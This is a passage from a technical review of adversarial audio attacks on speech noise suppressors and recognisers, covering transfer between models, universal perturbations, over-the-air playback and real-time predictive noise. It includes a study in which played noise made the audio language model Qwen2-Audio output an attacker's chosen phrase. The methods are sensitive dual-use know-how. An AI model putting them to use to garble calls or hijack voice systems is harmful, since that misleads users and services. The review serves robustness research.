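Liu and Wei conclude that most of the apparent robustness came from randomness that misdirected the attack, and a smaller part was genuine. Perturbations computed for two sets of random numbers had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best attack only to 0.17. An averaged attack on the speech model would probably do better than 0.47, but the image results give no reason to expect it to match an attack with frozen noise.

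Whether the misleading part counts as robustness depends on whether the attacker can predict the random numbers that the victim's device will use. Freezing the noise helps only if the attacker can predict them, so the randomness is a real obstacle to anyone who can't. But a program that always starts from the same seed, as developers often arrange so that they can reproduce results, would remove this obstacle.

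Randomness doesn't fully explain the speech result either. With frozen noise, the unlimited attack still had a WER of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for the direct model. The difference could be genuine resistance, or it could arise because the gradient has to pass back through the network 25 times. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing and exploding gradients, along with randomness and memory use, as the obstacles to attacking diffusion models.

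The results for different numbers of steps fit both explanations, because each extra step adds random numbers and also lengthens the chain. In image experiments, *ADBM* (2024) found that fewer steps made a random sampler much less robust but had no significant effect on a deterministic one, which suggests that randomness provides the robustness. In Makarov's table, however, removing ten steps helped the attacker at least as much as freezing all the noise. Attacks with frozen noise at 15, 25 and 35 steps would show whether chain length matters on its own.

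### More noise made the attack easier

The noise scale sets how much random noise the diffusion model starts from. Makarov and colleagues found that a larger scale made the model easier to steer. The WER fell from 0.69 at a scale of 0.3 to 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.28 at 0.7. If randomness protected the model, the WER should have risen instead.

Image models mostly behave as the simple account predicts. *ADBM* reports that robustness rose steadily as the program added more noise to the image. Liu and Wei found the same even with frozen random numbers, with accuracy under attack rising from 0.1% after 10 steps of added noise to 35.3% after 150. *NADD* (2026) therefore proposes injecting extra noise during sampling, arguing that it removes the perturbation.

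A difference in design may explain the contradiction. A basic image purifier adds noise to the picture and then works only from the noisy version, so the noise can mask the perturbation. SGMSE+ also starts from a noisy version, but its network receives the original recording again at every step, so the perturbation reaches it at full strength however much noise the program adds at the start. A larger scale might even help the attacker, because the model must then generate more of the speech itself, and its output is tied less closely to the real recording.

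This explanation is untested, and the pattern may not be reliable. Makarov and colleagues trained a separate model for each scale, so the trend comes from three training runs. All three attacks also missed the easy solution. A fair test would first improve the search until the unlimited attack brings the WER close to zero. It would then restore the limits, run thousands of steps with averaged gradients, and score the results on random numbers that the attack had not used.

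## Whether an attack carries over to other models and other sentences

Almost every attack described so far used the gradients of the model under attack and a recording that the attacker had in advance. A company can withhold the gradients by keeping its suppressor secret, but how much this protects its users depends on whether attacks transfer from one model to another. If a perturbation computed on an open-source suppressor such as Demucs also ruins the output of a secret one, the attacker doesn't need access to the secret model's weights. If it doesn't, the attacker has to get information out of the secret model itself, which takes more work.

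### Quiet perturbations worked on one model only

Schwarzer and colleagues took the perturbations they had computed for each suppressor and tried them on the other three. These are the average STOI changes:

| Model tested | Perturbation made for this model | Perturbations made for the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Demucs | −1.08 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Full-SubNet+ | −0.49 | +0.03 to +0.04 |
| FRCRN | −0.99 | +0.05 to +0.06 |
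| MP-SENet | −1.25 | +0.08 each time |

A perturbation lowered STOI by 0.49 to 1.25 on the model it was made for. On any other model, STOI rose by 0.03 to 0.08, which is about the normal benefit of denoising. For a given model, the rise barely depended on which other model the perturbation was made for. With MP-SENet, for example, STOI rose by 0.08 for all three perturbations made for other models, as one would expect if it denoised the recording as usual.

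The table doesn't show whether Full-SubNet+ is robust or whether effective perturbations are just hard to find using its gradients. When a model's gradients are misleading, a perturbation made for another model sometimes does more damage than a direct attack. That didn't happen here, but perturbations made for other models also failed on the three models known to be fragile, so this test could not have revealed a weakness in Full-SubNet+.

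Schwarzer and colleagues then tested three published checkpoints (sets of trained weights) of Demucs, dns48, dns64 and master64. To their surprise, perturbations did not transfer even between these closely related models.

They then ran a test designed to favour the attacker. They computed each perturbation on two of the checkpoints at once and tested it on the third. They also restored Qin's original masking thresholds, without the 12 dB reduction. The perturbations now made the output somewhat worse, but the speech stayed intelligible, and the damage was far smaller than in a direct attack under the same thresholds.

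The damage grew with background noise and room echo. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that these raise the masking thresholds, which allows louder attack noise, and that the extra loudness partly makes up for the missing gradients. That is plausible, but the test changed both the loudness and the number of source models, so we can't tell which helped. Random noise at the same thresholds would be a useful control, because any added noise might lower a suppressor's STOI slightly.

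### Small effects in music, larger ones with loud noise

Takahashi and colleagues had found a similar pattern in music separation. The table below shows how much the vocals' SDR, a measure of separation quality, fell. TasNet is another separation network that works on waveforms.

| Computed on | Tested on | SDR loss | Extra error energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Demucs | 5.83 dB | 283% |
| Demucs | Demucs trained with extra data | 1.20 dB | 32% |
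| Demucs | TasNet | 0.52 dB | 13% |
| Demucs | Open-Unmix | 0.19 dB | 4% |
| Open-Unmix | Open-Unmix | 2.66 dB | 85% |
| Open-Unmix | Demucs | 0.33 dB | 8% |

Training the same architecture with extra data removed about four fifths of the loss in decibels. If this holds more widely, a company that retrains an open-source model on its own recordings gets considerable protection from ready-made perturbations. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the perturbation still added 32% to the error energy.

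Takahashi and colleagues think TasNet was degraded more than Open-Unmix because its design is closer to that of Demucs. But Open-Unmix may also be more robust, since even a direct attack degraded it less than half as much as it did Demucs. Without a direct attack on TasNet, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

The smallest losses in the table are probably real, because the added noise by itself accounts for only about 0.03 dB. The Demucs perturbation must have affected even Open-Unmix, which lost 0.19 dB. An effect that small could easily fail to show up in STOI scores, so Schwarzer's zeros and Takahashi's small losses are compatible.

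Dong and colleagues found much more transfer between their two suppressors. The table gives the percentage points that the attack added to the word error rate:

| Computed on | Tested on MetricGAN+ | Tested on SEGAN |
|---|---|---|
| MetricGAN+ | 58.4 | 19.5 |
| SEGAN | 41.8 | 53.2 |

An attacker who had only MetricGAN+ would do a little over a third as much damage to SEGAN as an attacker who had SEGAN itself (19.5 against 53.2). An attacker who had only SEGAN would do almost three quarters as much damage to MetricGAN+ as one who had MetricGAN+ itself (41.8 against 58.4).

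Dong and colleagues call this weak transfer and conclude that a perturbation defeats only the model it was made for. Weak transfer suited their purpose, because they wanted a trusted organisation to be able to clean up a protected recording while a spying app could not. Schwarzer and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that audible perturbations do transfer. Each reading fits one half of the results. The MetricGAN+ perturbations lost two thirds of their effect on SEGAN, but the SEGAN perturbations still caused about 42 extra errors per hundred words on MetricGAN+, which would spoil most transcripts. (The text of Dong and colleagues' 2023 version describes the damage as slightly higher on MetricGAN+ than on SEGAN, but the 2022 figures show that it was lower.)

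Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to SEGAN's waveform-to-waveform design. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Demucs shares that design and perturbations made for it had no effect on the other three suppressors in Schwarzer's experiment. Some of the added errors may not involve transfer. Dong and colleagues' perturbations were probably audible, and they report no comparison with random noise of the same strength.

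### Why a louder perturbation might transfer

A rough calculation shows how loudness could account for the difference between Dong's results and Schwarzer's. For a small perturbation δ, the increase in the second model's loss is about

‖δ‖ · ‖g₂‖ · cos φ

where g₂ is the second model's gradient and φ is the angle between that gradient and δ. If the attacker had g₂, they could point δ straight along it and make cos φ equal to 1. A perturbation computed on another model points elsewhere. If cos φ is 0.1, the second model suffers a tenth of the damage, and the attacker needs ten times the amplitude, or 20 dB more, to make up for it. A limit 12 dB below the masking threshold leaves no room for that.

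Real attacks take thousands of steps and push the model far beyond the range where this approximation holds, so the formula can't predict actual scores. It still suggests that loud perturbations should transfer better. The results so far agree, but they are weak evidence because the two groups also used different models, objectives and scores.

The search method may matter as well. A perturbation optimized for 20,000 steps on one network has many chances to fit that network's peculiarities. Researchers who attack image classifiers have long known that iterative gradient methods, like the one Schwarzer used, transfer poorly for this reason. The result is therefore better evidence about ready-made perturbations than about ones deliberately built to transfer.

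### Image denoisers seem to share their weaknesses

Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023) at the Harbin Institute of Technology report the opposite result for photographs. In *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, they tested eleven image denoisers, including networks for known and unknown noise levels and hybrids that combine a network with classical mathematics. They found that the models shared almost the same set of adversarial examples. BM3D, a classical method that is not trained on data, was somewhat resistant.

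In a follow-up, *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks transfer between very different designs. They computed perturbations on DnCNN, a convolutional network that processes small neighbourhoods of pixels, and tried them on SwinIR, a transformer. Over twelve images, SwinIR's average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the squared error in decibels, fell from 30.4 to 29.4 dB, with losses on individual images between 0.5 and 2.3 dB.

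A loss of 1 dB means about 26% more squared error. That is close to the 1.20 dB that Takahashi and colleagues measured for transfer between two versions of Demucs, which is much less than the 5.83 dB from their direct attack. In an example from the 2023 image paper, a direct attack on DnCNN caused a loss of more than 4 dB. So image perturbations also seem to be much weaker on a different model, and the contrast with sound is partly due to how each group defines successful transfer. Some contrast remains, because Schwarzer's perturbations had no measurable effect on other models.

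Ning and colleagues tried to find out why the perturbations transfer by ruling out explanations. The SwinIR result is evidence against similar architecture as the cause. To test whether the training pictures mattered, they trained one copy of DnCNN on animals and another on landscapes, and perturbations still transferred in both directions. The remaining candidate was the noise in the training data. Developers of these denoisers make that data by adding Gaussian noise to pictures, which means adding an independent random number from a bell curve to each pixel.

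The theory behind this explanation concerns the length of the noise. Treat the noise on an image patch as a list x of n random numbers with standard deviation σ. Its squared length is a sum of n terms that each average σ², and in a long sum the fluctuations nearly cancel. For any small ε, if n is large enough, almost every sample satisfies

nσ²(1 − 2ε) < ‖x‖² < nσ²(1 + 2ε)

The noise used in training therefore lies almost entirely in a thin shell of radius σ√n. Information theorists call such a region a typical set. Adding a perturbation ξ changes the squared length to

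‖x + ξ‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖ξ‖² + 2⟨ξ, x⟩

and the last term is largest when ξ points in the same direction as the noise.

For a patch of 50 by 50 pixels with σ = 25, the shell has a radius of 1,250, and the length of a random noise sample typically differs from this by about 18. A perturbation of length 62.5, a twentieth of the noise's length, moves the sample well outside the shell if it is parallel to the noise, but adds less than 2 to the length if it is perpendicular. When Ning and colleagues rotated a perturbation around a noisy image, it did the most damage near the direction of the noise and none from 90 to 270 degrees away. They attribute this to the networks all having trained on the same shell, which makes them fail in the same places just outside it.

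This account has trouble explaining why DnCNN-B shares the weakness. A perturbation exactly parallel to the noise only makes the noise slightly stronger, and DnCNN-B was trained on a wide range of noise levels, so its training data must have included noise of that length many times. The theorems prove that the perturbation leaves the shell, but not that a network has to fail there. The process of elimination is also incomplete, since the networks may have other things in common, such as the error they minimise in training.

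If the explanation is right anyway, it would help explain why attacks on speech transfer so poorly. Speech suppressors train on many kinds of recorded noise at many levels, so they share no single thin shell. Researchers could test this by training two different suppressors only on Gaussian noise of one strength. If attacks then transferred between them, the training noise would be the likely cause.

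### Attacks on speech recognisers do transfer

Speech recognisers are more exposed to transfer than the suppressors in Schwarzer's test. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, present T-SemAttack, an attack on speech tokenisers. These are networks that turn speech into the units that a language model or a modern recogniser works with. The attacker needs no access to the target and computes the perturbation on four substitutes:

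- the encoder of the Whisper recogniser
- HuBERT, a network that learned from speech without transcripts
- S3Tokenizer, a speech tokeniser
- MFCCs, a standard summary of the spectrum that involves no neural network

If fₖ is the representation that substitute k produces, T-SemAttack minimises

Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ))

together with penalties for exceeding the masking thresholds and for the overall size of δ. The first term drives the altered recording's representation away from the original's in all four substitutes at once. The search takes 500 steps, or about 22 seconds of computing for each second of sound.

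Zhang and colleagues also tested random noise of similar strength, so their results show how much of the damage is due to the shape of the perturbation. These are word error rates on English recordings for seven recognisers that were not among the substitutes:

| Recogniser | Clean speech | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
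| FireRed-ASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% |
| iFlytek | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% |
| Doubao | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |

The last three are commercial services whose weights are secret. The attack still worked on them, although their error rates were well below the 111% and 157% it reached on Whisper and HuBERT, two of its own substitute models.

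The perturbation is not hidden the way Schwarzer's is. Its energy is about 1/40 of the recording's, compared with about 1/5,000 in Takahashi's transfer tests. Twenty volunteers rated the sound quality 3.0 out of 5 on average. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise level to a café's or a street's and say they aim to keep the recording usable, not to make the noise truly imperceptible.

### A perturbation that survives denoising

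T-SemAttack also bears directly on noise suppression, because Zhang and colleagues passed the attacked recordings through two suppressors before transcribing them. One was Denoiser, the published speech version of Demucs, and the other was DeepFilterNet3. The attack had not used either of them. On a second set of English recordings, the word error rates were:

| Recogniser | No suppressor | After Denoiser | After DeepFilterNet3 |
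|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 125.9% | 96.8% | 114.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 103.9% | 42.9% | 37.8% |

The suppressors more than halved VibeVoice's errors but left far too many for a useful transcript. When the noise was random, error rates after suppression were 3.0% or less. A perturbation can evidently pass through a suppressor and still mislead the recogniser behind it.

This failure differs from the one Schwarzer and colleagues produced. T-SemAttack makes recognisers fail, and the volunteers gave the attacked recordings 4.3 out of 5 for how well their words matched the originals. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether people could follow the speech after denoising. The result therefore suggests a risk for transcription services that rely on a suppressor to clean their input, but it does not show that someone on a call or wearing a hearing aid would hear gibberish.

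### Which difference matters

Several differences from Schwarzer's transfer test could each explain why T-SemAttack transfers. It is louder, it uses four varied substitute models, and it targets speech recognisers, which may have more in common with each other than noise suppressors do. Every recogniser has to extract the same words from a recording, whereas suppressors can clean it in many different ways.

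Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that different networks share sensitive directions. They collected the gradients from their substitutes and extracted the single direction these had most in common. On 30 recordings, a perturbation along that direction alone gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with that direction removed. This is good evidence that the substitutes share a direction. But HuBERT is one of the substitutes, so the experiment doesn't show that the same direction explains the damage to recognisers the attack had never used.

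Similar architecture seems to matter less for transfer than one might expect. It helped somewhat in Takahashi's experiment, where the retrained Demucs degraded more than the other networks. But Schwarzer's perturbations failed to transfer between checkpoints of Demucs, and the image perturbations transferred between very different designs. Strict masking is a better candidate for explaining failed transfer, because the clearest cases of transfer in sound all involve louder noise. Nobody yet knows how much louder a perturbation must be to transfer between suppressors, because the studies differ in too many other ways.

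An experiment with a larger ensemble would help show whether attacks can transfer. The attacker would minimise the summed STOI scores of several different suppressors, then test the result on a suppressor left out of the search. This would favour changes that harm all the models over changes that exploit the quirks of one. Schwarzer's ensemble had only two members, both versions of Demucs. Repeating the test at several masking offsets, with random noise at each offset for comparison, would separate the effect of using varied models from the effect of the adversarial noise's loudness. Schwarzer and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple transfer and say that more sophisticated techniques might change it.

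A query-based attack would avoid the need for transfer altogether. The attacker runs the secret suppressor on many slightly different inputs and estimates the gradient from its outputs. One common estimate is

g ≈ (1 / 2sK) · Σₖ [L(δ + s·uₖ) − L(δ − s·uₖ)] · uₖ

where L is the loss, s is a small step and u₁ to u_K are random directions. Each pair of runs shows whether moving along uₖ helps or hurts.

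Estimating the gradient by running the suppressor is hard because a recording has so many samples. With n samples and K random directions, each tested with a pair of runs, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about √(K/n). For a ten-second clip with 160,000 samples, a thousand pairs of runs give a cosine of about 0.08, and the attacker needs a new estimate at every step. The attacker could do better by searching over fewer variables, such as a coarse grid of frequencies and times, or by starting from a perturbation computed on a similar open model. Someone who has the suppressor as compiled software on their own computer can also run it as often as they like. Schwarzer and colleagues call for urgent research on this kind of attack.

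The results support only the narrow conclusion that a quiet perturbation made for one suppressor is very unlikely to harm another. Keeping a model secret therefore gives real protection against an attacker who reuses such a perturbation, and switching between models might also be a useful defence. The results don't show that a secret model would withstand an attacker who optimises for transfer or can query the model.

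### One perturbation for many sentences

The other limit on these attacks is that each perturbation fits one recording. A universal perturbation would work on many utterances, so the attacker could compute it once without knowing what the speaker would say. This would matter most for live speech.

Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make such perturbations under conditions that favoured the attacker. The background noise and room echo stayed the same, and only the speech changed. They took a gradient step on each utterance in turn.

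The perturbation has to stay hidden whichever sentence it accompanies, so it must meet the masking limits for all of them. In each cell of the spectrogram, the limit is therefore the lowest of the individual thresholds:

θ_U(l, k) = minₙ θₙ(l, k)

Suppose that three utterances allow 40, 35 and 12 dB in the same cell, because the first two have a vowel there and the third has a pause. The universal perturbation is then limited to 12 dB in that cell. With more utterances, almost every cell falls on a pause or a quiet frequency in at least one of them. If each utterance independently has a 50% chance of containing speech in a given cell, the chance that ten utterances all do is about one in a thousand.

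Speech therefore masks almost none of the perturbation, which has to stay below the shared background noise and the threshold of hearing in quiet. In a quiet room, it must be very faint. Schwarzer and colleagues found that universal perturbations caused only slight damage when kept imperceptible, and they attribute this to how little noise can be hidden.

The universal perturbation may also have failed because the speech is different every time, so it can't line up its waves with those of the speech, moment by moment, as a perturbation made for one known recording can. To see which obstacle matters more, researchers could attack a single known utterance under the intersected thresholds. If that attack also failed, the limits would be too tight for any perturbation. If it succeeded, the difficulty would be finding one signal that works on many sentences.

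Universal perturbations can carry over to new sentences and new speech recognisers at once when they are allowed to be loud. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) computed a single perturbation using 500 recordings and a small version of Whisper. They counted an attack as successful if the recogniser got at least half of the characters wrong. On 150 other recordings, it succeeded 84% of the time against commercial recognisers from Tencent and Alibaba, and 60% against iFlytek's.

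The drawback was a perturbation SNR of −7 dB, meaning the noise had about five times the energy of the speech, even though the search included a masking penalty. Sun and colleagues still found their perturbation less intrusive than two earlier universal attacks on recognisers. One of those, AdvDDoS, was about 3 dB louder and succeeded less often on all three commercial services, so loudness alone doesn't determine success.

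Ning and colleagues found that the harmful directions for images hardly depend on what a picture shows, but they do depend on the particular random noise in it. To use them, an attacker would have to know that noise in advance, which is no easier than knowing the speech.

An attack on a standard phrase that a speaker repeats may be more practical than one on a single exact recording or on any possible sentence. Air-traffic controllers, for example, use the same wording many times a day. If the attacker could line the perturbation up with the phrase, the loud and quiet moments would roughly coincide from one repetition to the next, so intersecting the thresholds would restrict the perturbation much less than it does for arbitrary sentences. Schwarzer and colleagues mention such phrases as likely targets, but their universal attack used varying speech.

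## Simulated playback through rooms

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker added the perturbation to a digital file. To disrupt a stranger's phone or hearing aid, the attacker would have to play it through a loudspeaker, and the room would change it on the way to the microphone. Schwarzer and colleagues simulated this by applying a room's echo to the perturbation as well as to the speech.

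### What the echo changes

With speech y, background noise b and room impulse response r, the suppressor in a direct attack receives r ∗ (y + b) + δ. Over the air it receives r ∗ (y + b + δ), so the masking limit applies to r ∗ δ, the perturbation together with its echoes:

level of r ∗ δ in cell (l, k) ≤ θ(l, k)

Turning down the cells of δ that are too loud no longer works, because each cell of r ∗ δ also contains echoes of what the attacker played earlier. A real room returns thousands of overlapping echoes, but suppose a room returns only one, half as strong as the original and one moment later, and the limits are 10 at the first moment and 3 at the second. If the attacker plays 10 and then nothing, the microphone receives 10 and then 5. The second value is over the limit, but the attacker has nothing to turn down at that moment. They could lower the first value to 6, or play −2 at the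 second moment to cancel part of the echo, which leaves an echo of −1 at the third. The better choice depends on how each sound affects the suppressor and on the limits at all later moments.

Another idea is to clip r ∗ δ itself and then look for a δ that produces the clipped sound, but there may not be one. For example, if an echo as strong as the direct sound arrives 5 milliseconds after it, the two cancel a steady 100 Hz tone completely, so no δ can produce a clipped sound that contains that tone.

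An attacker can add any sound to the file that they could deliver through the room, so under equal limits, the best over-the-air attack can't do more damage than the best direct attack.

### Getting back under the limit

Schwarzer and colleagues tried two remedies. One is to undo the room's effect approximately. Convolution with r multiplies each frequency ω of the perturbation by a complex number R(ω), so dividing by R(ω) would recover the sound to play. The result becomes enormous where R(ω) is close to zero, and Wiener deconvolution prevents this with a small constant ε:

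Δ(ω) ≈ Δʳ(ω) · R̄(ω) / (|R(ω)|² + ε)

Here Δʳ is the spectrum of the clipped sound that should arrive at the microphone, Δ is the spectrum of the sound to play, R̄ is the complex conjugate of R, and ε is 10⁻⁴. Where |R| is 1, the formula is almost exact. Where |R| is 0.01, the attacker would need to play 100 times the desired amplitude, but the formula gives only 50 times, so half of the desired sound arrives. Where |R| is 0.001, only about 1% arrives. These losses also change how the sound develops over time, which can push some cells over their limits again.

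The other remedy is gradient descent on the total excess over the thresholds:

g(δ) = Σ max(P(l, k) − (θ(l, k) − d), 0)

P(l, k) is the level of r ∗ δ in decibels, and the sum runs over all cells. The margin d is 1 dB, which puts the target slightly below the real limit so that the search doesn't stall just above it. If the limit is 28 dB, a cell at 30 dB adds 3 to the sum and a cell at 26 dB adds nothing. Qin and colleagues balanced a similar penalty against the success of the attack, but here the program reduces the excess separately after each attack step, until every cell is within the limit.

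Schwarzer and colleagues also used one Wiener step followed by gradient descent. To make the search easier, they adjusted the perturbation's spectrogram instead of its waveform, and they started with high thresholds and gradually lowered them.

The search still didn't always find a perturbation within the limit. One attack had not converged after three hours, and the researchers counted it as having done no damage. Because some intermediate perturbations exceeded the limit, they kept the last one from each run rather than the most harmful one, as they had in the direct attacks. Both choices probably make the over-the-air attack look slightly weaker than it is.

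### Results in simulated and recorded rooms

Three of the four suppressors still failed badly when the perturbation passed through a simulated room. The exception was Full-SubNet+, but its exploding gradients were an even bigger problem than before, so its result is again little evidence of robustness.

The attack needed louder noise, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the masking thresholds by 6 dB instead of 12, which doubles the permitted amplitude. They heard slight crackling and thought it would be hard to tell from minor distortion in real use. No listening test has checked this, because their ABX test used a limit 10 dB stricter.

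The main test mixed simulated and recorded room responses. When the researchers used only recorded ones, STOI still fell by more than 0.4 from input to output at background SNRs of 30 dB or lower. That is serious damage, but it could be much less than the direct attacks caused. Those lowered STOI by more than 1 on the three vulnerable models at 30 dB with echo. A fall of 0.4 would take an input from 0.90 to 0.50, but nobody has tested whether listeners can follow the output of these attacks.

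In recorded rooms, the attack also depended more on background noise than it did in the mixed test. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest this is because recorded rooms vary more in their acoustics. Quiet backgrounds also mask less of the attack noise, but weaker masking can't be the whole explanation, because the direct attacks worked even with almost no background noise.

Loosening the limit helped the over-the-air attack less than it helped the direct one. Schwarzer and colleagues aren't sure why. Their search may have failed to take advantage of the looser limit, or echo may smooth out the perturbation, which would protect the suppressor even from an attacker who knows the room. One could test this by taking a successful direct perturbation and computing the closest sound that the room can deliver. If that sound still did most of the damage, the search would be what limited the attack.

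### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation uses one r for everything, as if the voice, the background noise and the perturbation all came from the same place. In most rooms they don't, and the microphone receives

r₁ ∗ y + r₂ ∗ b + r₃ ∗ δ

The single-r version fits best when an announcement and the perturbation come out of the same loudspeaker. It also checks the masking limit only at the microphone. A person standing beside the attacker's loudspeaker would hear the perturbation much louder relative to the speech and might well notice it.

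The simulated attacker also knows r exactly, but r changes whenever the loudspeaker or the microphone moves. Sound at 4,000 Hz has a wavelength of about 8.6 centimetres, so moving the attacker's loudspeaker 4.3 centimetres closer to the microphone inverts that part of the perturbation relative to the speech. This could ruin an attack that depends on how the two waves line up. Hearing aids would be especially difficult targets, because their microphones move with the wearer's head.

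Other effects are missing because convolution is linear, meaning that doubling the input exactly doubles the output. A recorded r can include the frequency response of the loudspeaker and microphone, but real equipment also does things that no r can describe. Schwarzer and colleagues name three of them:

- Loudspeakers distort, especially small ones at high volume, which adds frequencies that were not in the signal.
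- Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down, so the suppressor receives different levels from those the attacker planned for.
- Codecs discard inaudible detail, which may include a well-hidden perturbation.

A codec hinders the attacker only if it comes before the suppressor. Attackers could include all three effects in the search, but each would slow the search and might require louder noise.

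### Tests with real loudspeakers

Nobody seems to have published a test of adversarial noise played through a real room to an ordinary noise suppressor. Schwarzer and colleagues list real playback among the steps an attacker would still have to work out. The closest is a physical test by Zhou and colleagues, but they used unaltered speech and had poisoned the suppressor's training data. Physical tests on other speech models are therefore the best available guide.

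Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, tried to make the Kaldi recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence without knowing the room. Their program invents a room between 2 and 15 metres long and wide, with a random reverberation time of up to one second. (Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB.) It computes that room's r, takes ten gradient steps, and then invents another room. The aim is a perturbation that works on average across all of them:

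maximise E_r [probability of the attacker's sentence given r ∗ (x + δ)]

Qin and colleagues had also used random simulated rooms, but their attack worked only in simulation. In the *Imperio* tests, a loudspeaker played the altered recordings about three metres from a microphone. The researchers made 20 recordings for each setting and played each five times. They counted a recording as a success only if Kaldi transcribed the attacker's sentence without errors. The "echo length" below is how many samples of r the attack took into account.

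| Real room | Echo length | WER against attacker's sentence | Successful recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, reverberation 0.42 s | 512 | 42.2% | 5 of 20 |
| Laboratory, reverberation 0.42 s | 8,192 | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
| The same, with masking thresholds | 8,192 | 69.6% | 2 of 20 |
| Laboratory, reverberation 0.65 s | 512 | 91.6% | 0 of 20 |
| Laboratory, reverberation 0.65 s | 8,192 | 68.7% | 2 of 20 |
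| Lecture room | 8,192 | 40.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Office | 8,192 | 74.0% | 1 of 20 |
| Office, loudspeaker outside the open door | 8,192 | 82.7% | 1 of 20 |

At best, a quarter of the recordings succeeded. That may be enough for an attacker who can prepare many recordings and pick the most reliable. However, preparing ten seconds of audio took about 80 minutes of computing with the shorter echo and four times as long with the longer one.

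The noise was also loud, averaging only 5.5 dB below the recording when measured over short segments, even with masking thresholds. People can still typically hear over-the-air attacks, according to Protopopov's *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026).

Schönherr and colleagues also concluded that attackers do better without information about the room. When they narrowed the range of simulated rooms to ones like the laboratory, the word error rate for speech rose from 42.2% to 65.0%. But the evidence is mixed, because across speech, music and birdsong, each version produced six fully successful recordings out of 60. The narrower version also used the laboratory's measured response only to check whether an attack had succeeded, not to compute its gradients. The experiment therefore suggests that an attacker can manage without measuring the room,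 but it doesn't show that knowing r exactly is useless.

A more recent test shows how much preparation matters. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as input. When they fed the noise to the model as a file, it output the attacker's phrase every time. They then played noise from a Chromebook and recorded it on an iPhone 15:

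| Random changes during the search | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time and added noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and deleted frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Deleting random frequency bands stops the attack from relying on any one part of the spectrum, which a cheap loudspeaker might not reproduce. The percentages come from running the model with ten random seeds, not from playing the noise in many rooms, so they are less reliable than they look.

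Changing the sample rate of the recorded attack by 20% in either direction reduced its success from 100% to zero, although the attack in the original file still worked after the same change. EnCodec, a neural audio codec, also reduced the recorded attack's success to zero at every setting tested. An attack that still works after playback may therefore fail easily when the audio is processed further.

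This attacker plays noise by itself and doesn't need to hide it under speech. In an experiment closer to garbling a call, Sadasivan and colleagues also played adversarial noise along with 25 recordings of speech. They measured the perplexity of the model's transcripts, which is higher when the model is less certain of its words. Perplexity averaged 14.1 with adversarial noise, 3.0 with random noise of similar strength and 1.0 with neither.

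Attacks that aim only to cause errors have also survived playback in a test on a larger set of recordings. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers played 100 altered utterances to smartphones indoors. The recogniser's word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech played the same way. The setup helped the attacker because the volume was fixed, the phones faced the loudspeaker, and the speech and the attack came from the same source.

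These results make a physical attack on a noise suppressor plausible, but not under limits as strict as Schwarzer's. Their attack needed an extra 6 dB even when the attacker knew the room exactly. A perturbation that has to work in many rooms would probably need to be even louder.

### Knowing the words in advance

Schwarzer's main attack needs the whole clip and about an hour of computing, so it can't be used on a live conversation. An attacker who controls part of the audio path could delay the speech, but an hour is too long, and nobody can delay a voice that reaches the microphone directly through the air.

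Fixed phrases, such as evacuation orders, are much easier to attack because the attacker can prepare the perturbation in advance. This is easiest if a station plays the same recording every day. If a person speaks the phrase, the perturbation has to work despite variations in pitch and rhythm.

The attacker must also start the perturbation at the right moment. At 4,000 Hz, a timing error of an eighth of a millisecond inverts the wave. An attacker who can alter the announcement file avoids this problem, because the speech and the perturbation then play from the loudspeaker together.

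Training an attack on random time shifts can make it less sensitive to timing. *AudiDoS* (Gong, Ramos and colleagues, 2019) used this method against a model that recognises 35 spoken keywords. The researchers computed one second of noise that works on any keyword and played it in a loop from a phone next to the microphone. In a computer test, the model's error rate was 87% when the noise was synchronised with the speech and 78% when it wasn't. In a real office, the error rate was 74 to 78%, compared with 48% for equally strong random noise and 20 to 37% with no added noise. The researchers could hear the noise close to the phone. An attacker could also use random time shifts when training noise for a single known phrase, but nobody seems to have tried this on a noise suppressor.

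When the attacker can't know the speech in advance, the remaining option is to predict what noise will disrupt it. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) trains a network to do this, to protect conversations from eavesdropping software. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of noise, to be played half a second later. From the first two seconds of a sentence, for example, it produces the noise for seconds 2.5 to 3. It learns noise that can disrupt the software across many possible continuations of the sentence, without guessing the coming words. Computing the noise takes 14 milliseconds, which leaves most of the half second for recording and playback.

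They tested this on the DeepSpeech recogniser, with and without a neural noise suppressor in front of it. These are the word error rates:

| Added noise | Recogniser alone | Behind a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Random noise of the same amplitude | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| PGD on speech already heard | 20.5% | 27.7% |
| Predicted noise | 80.2% | 47.0% |
| PGD on the whole utterance | 100.9% | 28.0% |

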